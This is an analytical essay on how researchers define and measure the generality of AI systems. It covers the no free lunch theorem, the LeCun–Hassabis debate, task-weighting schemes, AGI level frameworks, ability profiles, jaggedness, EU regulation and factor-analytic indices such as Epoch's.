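A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 is often taken to rule out general ability. It concerns algorithms that search for good values of an unknown function by checking one point at a time. Suppose an algorithm a checks m different points of a function f, which maps a finite set of points to a finite set of values, and finds the sequence of values d. Wolpert and Macready proved that the sum over all such functions, Σ P(d | f, m, a), is the same for every algorithm. So if all functions are equally likely and performance depends only on the values found, no algorithm does better on average than any other, including one that picks points at random.

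An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player who opens two boxes will find at least one coin in six of the eight, whichever boxes the player opens, even if the player uses the first result to choose the second box.

Now suppose the boxes stand in a row, and whenever one holds a coin, so does every box to its right. This leaves only four arrangements. A player who opens the rightmost box first finds a coin immediately in three of them, while a player who opens the leftmost box first does so in only one. Restricting where the coins can be has made one strategy better than the other.

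Giving every function equal weight means assuming a world without regularities. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign a yes or no to 1,000 points, and fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of them has a description shorter than 900 bits. Nearly all the rest are noise, in which the answers already seen give no clue to the others. The physical world is highly structured. For example, objects persist, causes precede effects and nearby places have similar weather. A system can be general over worlds like this one by exploiting the regularities they share.

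Some critics cite the 1997 no free lunch theorem against universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all environments are weighted equally, whereas their formula weights them unequally. They allow that some other theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve. The no free lunch theorem does show that any advantage an algorithm has comes from its fit with some class of problems, so a claim of generality has to state the class.

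### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 this became the subject of a public quarrel, which The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes at length. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people seem general to themselves but are specialised, and gave chess as an example. He said "We suck" at it because human memory is too small to search through the tree of possible moves as a computer does. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI a misnomer.

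Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. But he wrote that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains are "approximate Turing Machines" (a Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program). He found it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

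LeCun and his co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, so there are about 2 to the power 10³⁰ different rules for giving a yes-or-no answer to each combination. A brain that stored 10¹⁵ bits could represent at most 2 to the power 10¹⁵ of those rules. By this count, people are extremely specialised. But there is little reason to count every rule equally, because nearly all of them are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn.

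Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a child who learns long addition can do infinitely many sums with one method. Their argument is more convincing in a weaker form, which is that on a fixed budget a specialist will often beat a generalist at the specialist's own task.

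Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has a different weakness, which is that it assumes unlimited time and memory. Under that assumption, even an old home computer could run any program, including any learning program, so most of the differences that the word "general" should mark disappear. His better evidence is the list of things people have learned to do that evolution cannot have prepared them for. The chess example does little to weaken this evidence, because it concerns how well people play rather than whether they can learn the game. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is a better example of a gap in human abilities, though some blind people learn a modest version of it.

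A paper by LeCun and his co-authors proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that they do and can also fill gaps in human skills. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, places a similar emphasis on learning. But calling tasks "important" weights them without giving numbers, so LeCun and his co-authors, like everyone else, still have to choose which tasks to count and how much weight to give each.

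### What humans do or can do

Hassabis and many others count the tasks that humans can do. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, in a 2025 paper quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, use a similar definition, which requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". A list of human tasks has two practical advantages over the set of all computable environments. Every task on it is known to be possible, and people's results can serve as a comparison.

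The tasks people spend their time on are only some of the tasks humans can do. If researchers weighted tasks by the hours people spend on them, cooking, driving and conversation would count for a lot and proving new theorems for almost nothing. If they instead listed every task that any human has ever done, proving new theorems would be included even if only one mathematician had done it. Hassabis takes this second approach and requires *all* human cognitive abilities, so he needs no weights, but a system that lacks even one ability is disqualified.

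People who agree on such a list can still disagree about how much of it remains to be achieved. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) endorses Hassabis's definition but rejects his later estimate that AGI would arrive in 2030, give or take a year.

Goldfeder and colleagues call all such definitions inconsistent, because a list based on one species isn't general. This is mostly an objection to the label, and using the term "human-level breadth" instead would answer it. Their more substantial objection is that a list of human tasks leaves out valuable work that no person can do, such as predicting the shapes of millions of proteins. A system could get much better at such work without coming any closer to meeting the definition.

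### Economic value

The weights can also come from the economy. Nils Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's definition of AGI both count work that people pay for, and OpenAI's benchmark GDPval draws its tasks from large sectors of the US economy. The natural weight for a task is then its share of total pay. One advantage is that millions of employers and customers decide what matters, rather than a few researchers. But this weighting leaves out unpaid work, such as cooking for one's own family, even when a restaurant would pay someone to cook the same meal.

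The weights change as wages and prices change. Suppose employers pay $70 billion a year for software, $20 billion for letters and $10 billion for deliveries. These amounts give the weights under which system A scored 0.74. A is so good at software that the price of programming falls by 90%, while employers buy the same amount of everything. They now pay $7 billion for software out of a total of $37 billion, so its weight falls from 0.70 to 0.19. Neither system has changed, but A's score drops to 0.47, below B's 0.60, because A made programming cheaper.

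Under weights like these, a system could approach the threshold of "most economically valuable work" and then fall back as the work it had mastered became cheap. Researchers could avoid this by fixing the weights at one year's wages, as statisticians do with some price indices. The measure would then be stable but would gradually come to describe an economy that no longer existed. Goldfeder and colleagues note that the set of tasks also keeps growing. A job that appeared after the weights were fixed would have no weight.

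### Whether a finite benchmark can represent general ability

Researchers can test only a small part of whatever set of tasks they choose. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no benchmark can represent general ability. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, and finds the outdoors behind a door marked "Everything Else". Raji and colleagues see the same mistake in benchmarks for "language understanding" or "visual understanding". Adding more test data would not fix it, in their view, because any set of data is finite, specific and tied to a context.

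Raji and colleagues mainly examine ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English language tests. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly by practical criteria such as licensing and file formats. Of the eight final tasks that Raji and colleagues list, four involved drawing inferences from sentences. They call such collections "samples of convenience". Microsoft nevertheless described a model's above-human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, as a milestone toward general AI.

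The best reply is that a finite sample can represent an infinite population. If researchers draw 1,000 tasks at random from a distribution Q, a system's success rate on them will usually fall within about 3 percentage points of its true rate, whether Q covers ten thousand tasks or infinitely many. Opinion polls rely on the same principle. So Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse and representative sample at the time of testing, not a permanent list of core tasks.

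Random sampling answers the objection that benchmarks are finite, but not the objection that their tasks are chosen for convenience, because a random sample needs something to draw from. Computable environments are easy to sample because a computer can generate random programs. For paid work, a database such as O\*NET offers a rough list of tasks. Nobody has a list of everything people can do, so a benchmark of "general" human ability will reflect whatever tasks its makers thought of and could obtain. A sample also becomes less representative once developers can train on it. Raji and colleagues would rather keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities with audits, deliberately difficult examples and error analysis.

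They also quote a warning from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff that applies even to a perfect sample of tasks. A program that identifies 80% of irises correctly may be good enough for a botanist, but one that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones might need to be right 99% of the time. In an average, 80% accuracy counts equally for both tasks.

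## Generality as the range of tasks a system can do

An average success rate combines how many tasks a system can do with how well it does them. To separate the two, researchers can set a standard for each task and measure generality as the number of tasks on which a system meets it. A system that identifies irises accurately enough for a botanist and mushrooms accurately enough for a mushroom picker is more general than one that meets only the botanist's standard, whatever their average success rates.

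### The Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. It sets most of the targets by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

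| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
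| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's level is the lowest performance it shows across most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues thought that the ChatGPT of 2023 was Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they classed it as Emerging AGI. They also matched other definitions of AGI to the levels in their table. They judged that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing Emerging AGI when they said that AGI had arrived, and that the definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. Much of the argument over GPT-6 Astra was about which level should be called AGI.

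"Competent AGI" may require more breadth than any person has. An experienced accountant is probably at or above the median for accountants, and perhaps for a few other skills, but is unlikely to also match the median translator of Portuguese, organic chemist and tournament chess player. If the list includes much specialised work, nobody reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of the tasks.

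A system's level also depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose there are 100 tasks. System C is at the 95th percentile on 60 of them and at the 20th on the rest, while system D is at the 55th percentile on all 100. If a bare majority is enough, C is an Expert AGI and D is a Competent one. If a system has to meet the standard on 90 tasks, D is still Competent but C drops to Emerging. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high, though below 100%, and leave the exact figure as an open research question.

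"Levels of AGI" doesn't list the tasks to test, because nobody could list everything a general system might do. It recommends a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers could challenge a system's level by looking for things that people can typically do and the system can't. But if a system can reach a level without doing every task, a few such failures won't be enough to show that its level is wrong.

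### Degrees of generality

The table has six rows for performance but only two columns for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that breadth comes in degrees too, and that regulators need to know the degree because a broad system can spread risks across many sectors. They propose five levels, plus a null level for systems that can do nothing. An agent at G.1, such as AlphaGo, has mastered a single task. At G.2 it has mastered a set of closely related tasks, such as those involved in driving a Waymo car. At G.3 it works across several domains that call for different cognitive abilities, at G.4 across most human cognitive domains, and at G.5 across all of them.

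This scale distinguishes AlphaGo from a self-driving car, although both would count as narrow under the Levels of AGI. It distinguishes less well among language models, because G.3 covers everything from two domains to almost half of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore put ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a computer. The number of domains depends on how finely somebody divides them, just as the number of tasks in a job does.

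The scale is also vague about performance. It calls G.3 "multiple task domain mastery", but Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as little better than an unskilled person at most tasks. A finer scale of breadth would still need a standard for each task. Evaluators could report the share of tasks on which a system reaches each performance level. System C would then be Expert on 60% of tasks and below Competent on the rest, while System D would be at least Competent on every task but Expert on none. These shares give more information than either label and avoid the need to define "most".

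### Ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence

Another approach tests a short list of abilities instead of an open-ended list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental test scores tend to correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

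One standard version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, and made ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
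| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tests are easy for people. In one, the system has to recall what it discussed with the user the day before, and in another it has to find a path through a maze. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. They accept that different evaluators may get different totals.

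These scores are from October 2025, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no newer scores, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used these in November 2026. Some are probably out of date. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which means working out unstated rules from feedback, but Astra completed nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3, which require much the same skill.

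*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that because the list of abilities comes from psychology, nobody can quietly drop one after seeing that a favoured system lacks it. The paper also notes that the score measures coverage of different domains, and that a system could score well without being able to transfer its abilities to new conditions.

It's less clear that a score of 100% corresponds to a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the tests to people. They describe 100% as mastery of every ability tested, and their sample questions include an integral and the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride. Many university graduates would lose points on these, so a system could match a typical graduate and still score below 100%.

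Under equal weighting, the score depends on how the list divides abilities. The standard version separates general from specialist knowledge and treats long-term memory as one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two kinds of knowledge and split long-term memory in two. With the standard division, GPT-5 would have scored about 64% instead of 57%, assuming it did equally well on both kinds of knowledge. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of the total weight to sensing and movement. Under that weighting, a system with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, but say they chose equal ones to reward breadth.

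### Averages and weakest links

If a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth, its arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 90%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together) is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and that its high score would hide how limited it was.

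How much a missing ability matters depends on how many abilities a typical task needs. Suppose each task needs a random selection of the ten, and the system fails whenever the missing one is among them. If every task needs only one ability, the system can do 90% of tasks, as the arithmetic mean suggests. If every task needs three, it can do 70%, and if every task needs five, 50%. Its success rate falls to zero only if every task needs all ten. So neither mean is correct in general, and the better choice depends on facts about the tasks that a list of abilities doesn't include.

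The geometric mean also exaggerates small differences near zero. If the tenth score rises from 0% to 1%, the geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%, although the system's memory is still terrible.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single mean by averaging over a whole family of them. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, each member of the family is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

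At p = 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth. This gives GPT-5, which scored zero for memory storage, a geometric mean of 16% instead of the true value of zero. Replacing each zero with a thousandth would have given 31%. Fourati also starts from a total of 58%, while the published scores add up to 57%. Correcting both the zero replacement and the total lowers GPT-5's final score only from 24% to about 22%.

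The argument for a strict mean is that abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and in many machines the weakest part limits the whole. Fourati adds that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because there is no reason for a score on one set of puzzles to equal a mean over ten abilities.

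A bigger problem with strict means is that the result depends on how finely each ability is divided. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, with full marks for deduction and planning but none for adaptation. When Fourati recalculated the score for this ability as a weighted geometric mean of its parts, the score fell from 70% to 19%. Any ability may turn out to have a part that scores zero if someone divides it finely enough. Dividing an ability doesn't change the arithmetic mean, as long as the parts keep the same total weight.

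*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a system's worst result within each family of abilities, rather than a mean across abilities, and sets a separate minimum for every family at each level. This is a sensible way to certify a system for a job in which every family matters. It is less useful for tracking progress, because a system can improve a great deal without reaching the next level.

### Ten faculties and a human baseline

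Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's whole profile as well as its total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) makes the profile the main result. Its framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

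This list overlaps only partly with the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, while *A Definition of AGI* gives theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe) only 2 of its 100 points. Mathematics gets 10 of those points but is not a separate faculty in DeepMind's list. Both groups started from research on the human mind, which evidently leaves a lot of freedom in choosing what to count.

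DeepMind's plan supplies the human comparison that *A Definition of AGI* lacks. Evaluators would test each faculty with a wide range of tasks, kept private so that developers could not train on the answers. An independent party would check the tasks and results. A large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

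The paper contains no such measurements, and its three example profiles are invented. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academic researchers to create such tests.

They also slightly overstate the case when they write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. It would outperform half of the people on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would be below the median on all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger, but still less than half.

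Researchers also disagree about whether to let systems use tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long prompts as "capability contortions", which use a strength to cover up a weakness in memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what users get. But they concede that a system that looks up a historical event has shown only that it can search. The difference between searching and remembering hardly matters to a user who wants the date of a battle, but it matters a lot to one who asks about a private conversation from last week, which no search engine can find.

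### Jaggedness

GPT-5's profile shows full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for this kind of unevenness relative to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The term goes back to a 2023 field experiment in which, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other forms. For example, larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on particular benchmarks, and extra reasoning computation can reduce accuracy.

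Jaggedness makes tests designed for people harder to interpret when they are given to AI systems. GPT-4 earned full marks for writing but none for recognising letters, which was tested with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". A person who can write a clear paragraph knows the letters, so someone testing people can infer one skill from the other. Similarly, GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for tests of speech sounds, such as whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A few short tests can measure a broad ability in people because those who do well on one task tend to do well on related ones. When an AI system's results don't follow this pattern, the same tests provide much less evidence about the tasks they leave out.

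There is still a good argument for starting from human abilities, because they can explain failures. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly failed at a task involving chess endgames. It had already loaded chess software that could have checked whether its positions were valid, but didn't use it for that. The paper attributes this to a lack of metacognition rather than of chess knowledge. If this diagnosis is right, it is useful because it predicts similar failures in work unrelated to chess. The paper acknowledges that later models may get this example right.

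However, a list of human abilities leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and expect to revise their list as AI systems develop more such abilities. They also think that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines. A human list is therefore a reasonable way to measure how close a system is to human breadth, but a poor way to compare two systems whose strengths are mostly non-human.

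Dhar and colleagues describe unevenness without any list of abilities, by plotting a system's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at each point. System E solves every task up to 5 and nothing harder, while system F solves half of the tasks at every difficulty. Both average 50%, but E's failures are predictable and F's are not. Dhar and colleagues, building on earlier work by Hernández-Orallo, calculate the spread S of a system's successes as follows:

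S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the solved tasks. Generality is defined as 1/S, which is 0.31 for E and 0.15 for F. But a system that solved every task of difficulty 0 to 10 would score only 0.11, lower than both E and F, because its successes are spread over the whole range. The measure is therefore informative only for systems with similar average performance.

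### Generality in EU law

Breadth is also a legal category in the European Union, because the AI Act places special obligations on providers of general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's definition of such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many other systems or applications. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, what makes two tasks distinct, or how well a model must perform a task to count as competent.

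The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to help identify general-purpose models. Their indicative criterion is that the model's training took more than 10²³ operations and that it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model above that threshold can still not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

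Compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it from the hardware and training time, without testing the model or agreeing on a list of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite two studies from 2024 in which the capabilities of AI systems were highly correlated with the compute used to train them. Wang and colleagues point out that regulators who want a single rule for general-purpose models have few alternatives, since the models' many uses have little in common except technical properties such as compute and size.

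Training compute is only loosely connected to breadth, though. A developer could spend any amount of compute teaching a program a single board game, and better training methods let newer models achieve the same breadth with less. Wang and colleagues also object that compute is a poor guide to harm. The same model, with the same training compute, may discriminate when it screens job applicants, invent facts or expose a client's secrets when it drafts legal documents, and produce unsuitable material when it writes children's stories. They would rather regulate uses and their effects. A rule about hiring would apply equally to a specialised screening program and a general chatbot, so nobody would have to decide how general either is.

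## Generality as a common ability behind many scores

Researchers can look for a common ability that explains why a system succeeds at many tasks, instead of counting the tasks it can do. If such an ability exists, scores on a few benchmarks should predict scores on many others, perhaps including some that nobody has written yet. The idea comes from the study of human intelligence.

### The general factor

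People who score above average on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to score above average on others, such as arithmetic or shape puzzles. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed that performance on all mental tests depends partly on one general factor, which psychologists call *g*.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so in perfect step and 0 if there is no such trend. Factor analysis is used to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for a table of correlations. Each test has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. If one factor is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if vocabulary has a loading of 0.9, arithmetic 0.8 and shapes 0.7, then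 vocabulary and arithmetic should correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and shapes at 0.63, and arithmetic and shapes at 0.56.

In practice, researchers measure the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. Three tests are too few to check the theory, because one factor can fit almost any three positive correlations. Suppose they add a test of mental rotation, and its correlations with vocabulary and arithmetic imply a loading of 0.6. It should then correlate with the shapes test at 0.42. If the measured correlation is 0.7, the two tests share something besides *g*, such as spatial ability, and the analysis needs a second factor.

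AI systems that score well on one test also tend to score well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac of 591 language models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. Researchers disagree about how many factors there are besides the general one. One study of 29 models found three factors in all and another of 60 models found eight, partly because the number depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

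### Ability and difficulty

An average score treats hard and easy questions alike. Item response theory, which test designers developed for people, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the chance of success is a logistic (S-shaped) function of ability minus difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

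Because only the difference matters, the formula can compare systems that never took the same test. Suppose a 2024 model took only an easy benchmark, a 2026 model took only a hard one, and a 2025 model took both. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the questions within each benchmark are equally difficult.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% | Not tested (predicted 5%) | 0 |
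| 2025 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| 2026 | Not tested (predicted 98%) | 73% | 4 |

The scale needs a starting point, so we set the difficulty of the easy benchmark to 0. The 2024 model's 50% then implies an ability of 0, and the 2025 model's 88% implies an ability of 2. Since the 2025 model got only 27% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be one unit above the model's ability, at 3. The 2026 model got 73% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The formula also predicts the two missing scores.

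A fuller version gives each question a slope as well as a difficulty. A question with a steep slope sharply separates strong systems from weak ones, so it counts for more. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two models with the same accuracy can then get different ability estimates because they failed on different questions.

The theory assumes that once ability and difficulty are fixed, the remaining errors are random. Jo and Wilson argue that this is reasonable for people but false for AI systems, whose answers can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings or the preceding instructions. They would define ability as an average over natural phrasings of each question, but most benchmarks use only one. The harness can have an even larger effect. If an evaluator treated GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 (62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another)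 as chances of success, the formula would give two ability estimates for the same model more than six units apart, a larger gap than the one between the 2024 and 2026 models in the table.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses this method to combine nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, announced in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A single benchmark is useful for only one to three years before the best models score close to the maximum, so tracking progress for longer requires joining old benchmarks to new ones. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve that gives the expected score at every value of the index. A benchmark with a steep curve goes from very hard to very easy within a few index points, so it can distinguish models over a narrower range than one with a shallow curve.

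The points have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so a model at 140 is not twice as capable as one at 70. The points get their meaning from the scores that go with them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano at high reasoning effort has an index value of 138.8 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini at medium effort is about three points higher, at 142.0, and scored 19%.

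Differences of a point or two may mean little. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 and the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with overlapping 90% confidence intervals. Trends over a year or more are clearer. After OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) in September 2024, the highest index value rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

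The index cannot show that AI systems have a general ability, because the method assumes one. It gives every model a single number, however uneven its abilities are. If a model is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics, its index value will fall somewhere in between and predict both scores badly. Testing the assumption requires examining the variation in scores that a single number doesn't explain.

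### One capability or many

Zhu tested whether one number is enough to summarize a model's scores, and especially whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that academic tests do not. The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. Artificial Analysis tests every model in the same harness. The main analysis covers 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long texts and following instructions. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and the thresholds for success before analysing the scores.

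Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.79. The best single summary of the scores accounted for 79% of the variation, equivalent to 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks. In the structural test, a further factor had to account for more variation than expected by chance in a table of random numbers of the same size. The threshold was equivalent to 1.57 benchmarks, and the second factor accounted for only 0.91. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

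For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Summarising them with three factors instead raised this to 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1.

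The first test found one dimension, while the second found useful information in more than one. Zhu explains that the tests have different thresholds for detecting additional dimensions. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to stand out from chance, but even a slight improvement in prediction can be detected if it recurs across many models.

The structural test examined whether the economic benchmarks belong together as a group, whereas the predictive test examined whether a single number loses information. The predictive result had little to do with economic benchmarks in particular, since using three factors improved predictions slightly more for the eight non-economic benchmarks (0.048 on average). When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu also kept the other three as predictors, so a prediction for GDPval could use Terminal-Bench scores. Three factors predicted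 better than one only with linear methods; the order reversed with decision-tree methods, although their predictions were worse overall. These results suggest that one number captures most of what distinguishes these models but misses a little.

### Whether the factor is an ability

Even a very strong common factor might not be an ability. Cars got better brakes, fuel economy and radios between 1960 and 2020, so these qualities are correlated across all the cars of that period. But engineers improved each part separately, so the correlation doesn't reflect a "general car ability". AI developers may likewise be improving programming, mathematics and customer service separately.

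Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. In a version of the analysis with three factors, removing the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts reduced the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just below the 15 that Zhu had specified in advance, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But a single dominant factor remained, which suggests that progress over time does not fully explain it. Zhu advises comparing models released at about the same time, because a ranking that mixes older and newer models is largely a ranking by date.

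Model size is another possible explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). This is a weaker objection, because a larger model may do better at everything by acquiring some common ability. But it could also just have room to memorise more about each subject, and correlations between scores can't distinguish these two possibilities.

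Developers also train their models on much of the same public text, and often on practice problems that resemble well-known benchmarks. If one company prepares thoroughly for all the popular benchmarks and another doesn't, the first company's models will score higher on all of them. That would produce a common factor even if none of the preparation helped with anything else.

Another objection, which psychologists have made to Spearman's *g* for over a century, is that test scores can correlate without a single ability behind them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. A table of these correlations will look as if a single factor had produced it.

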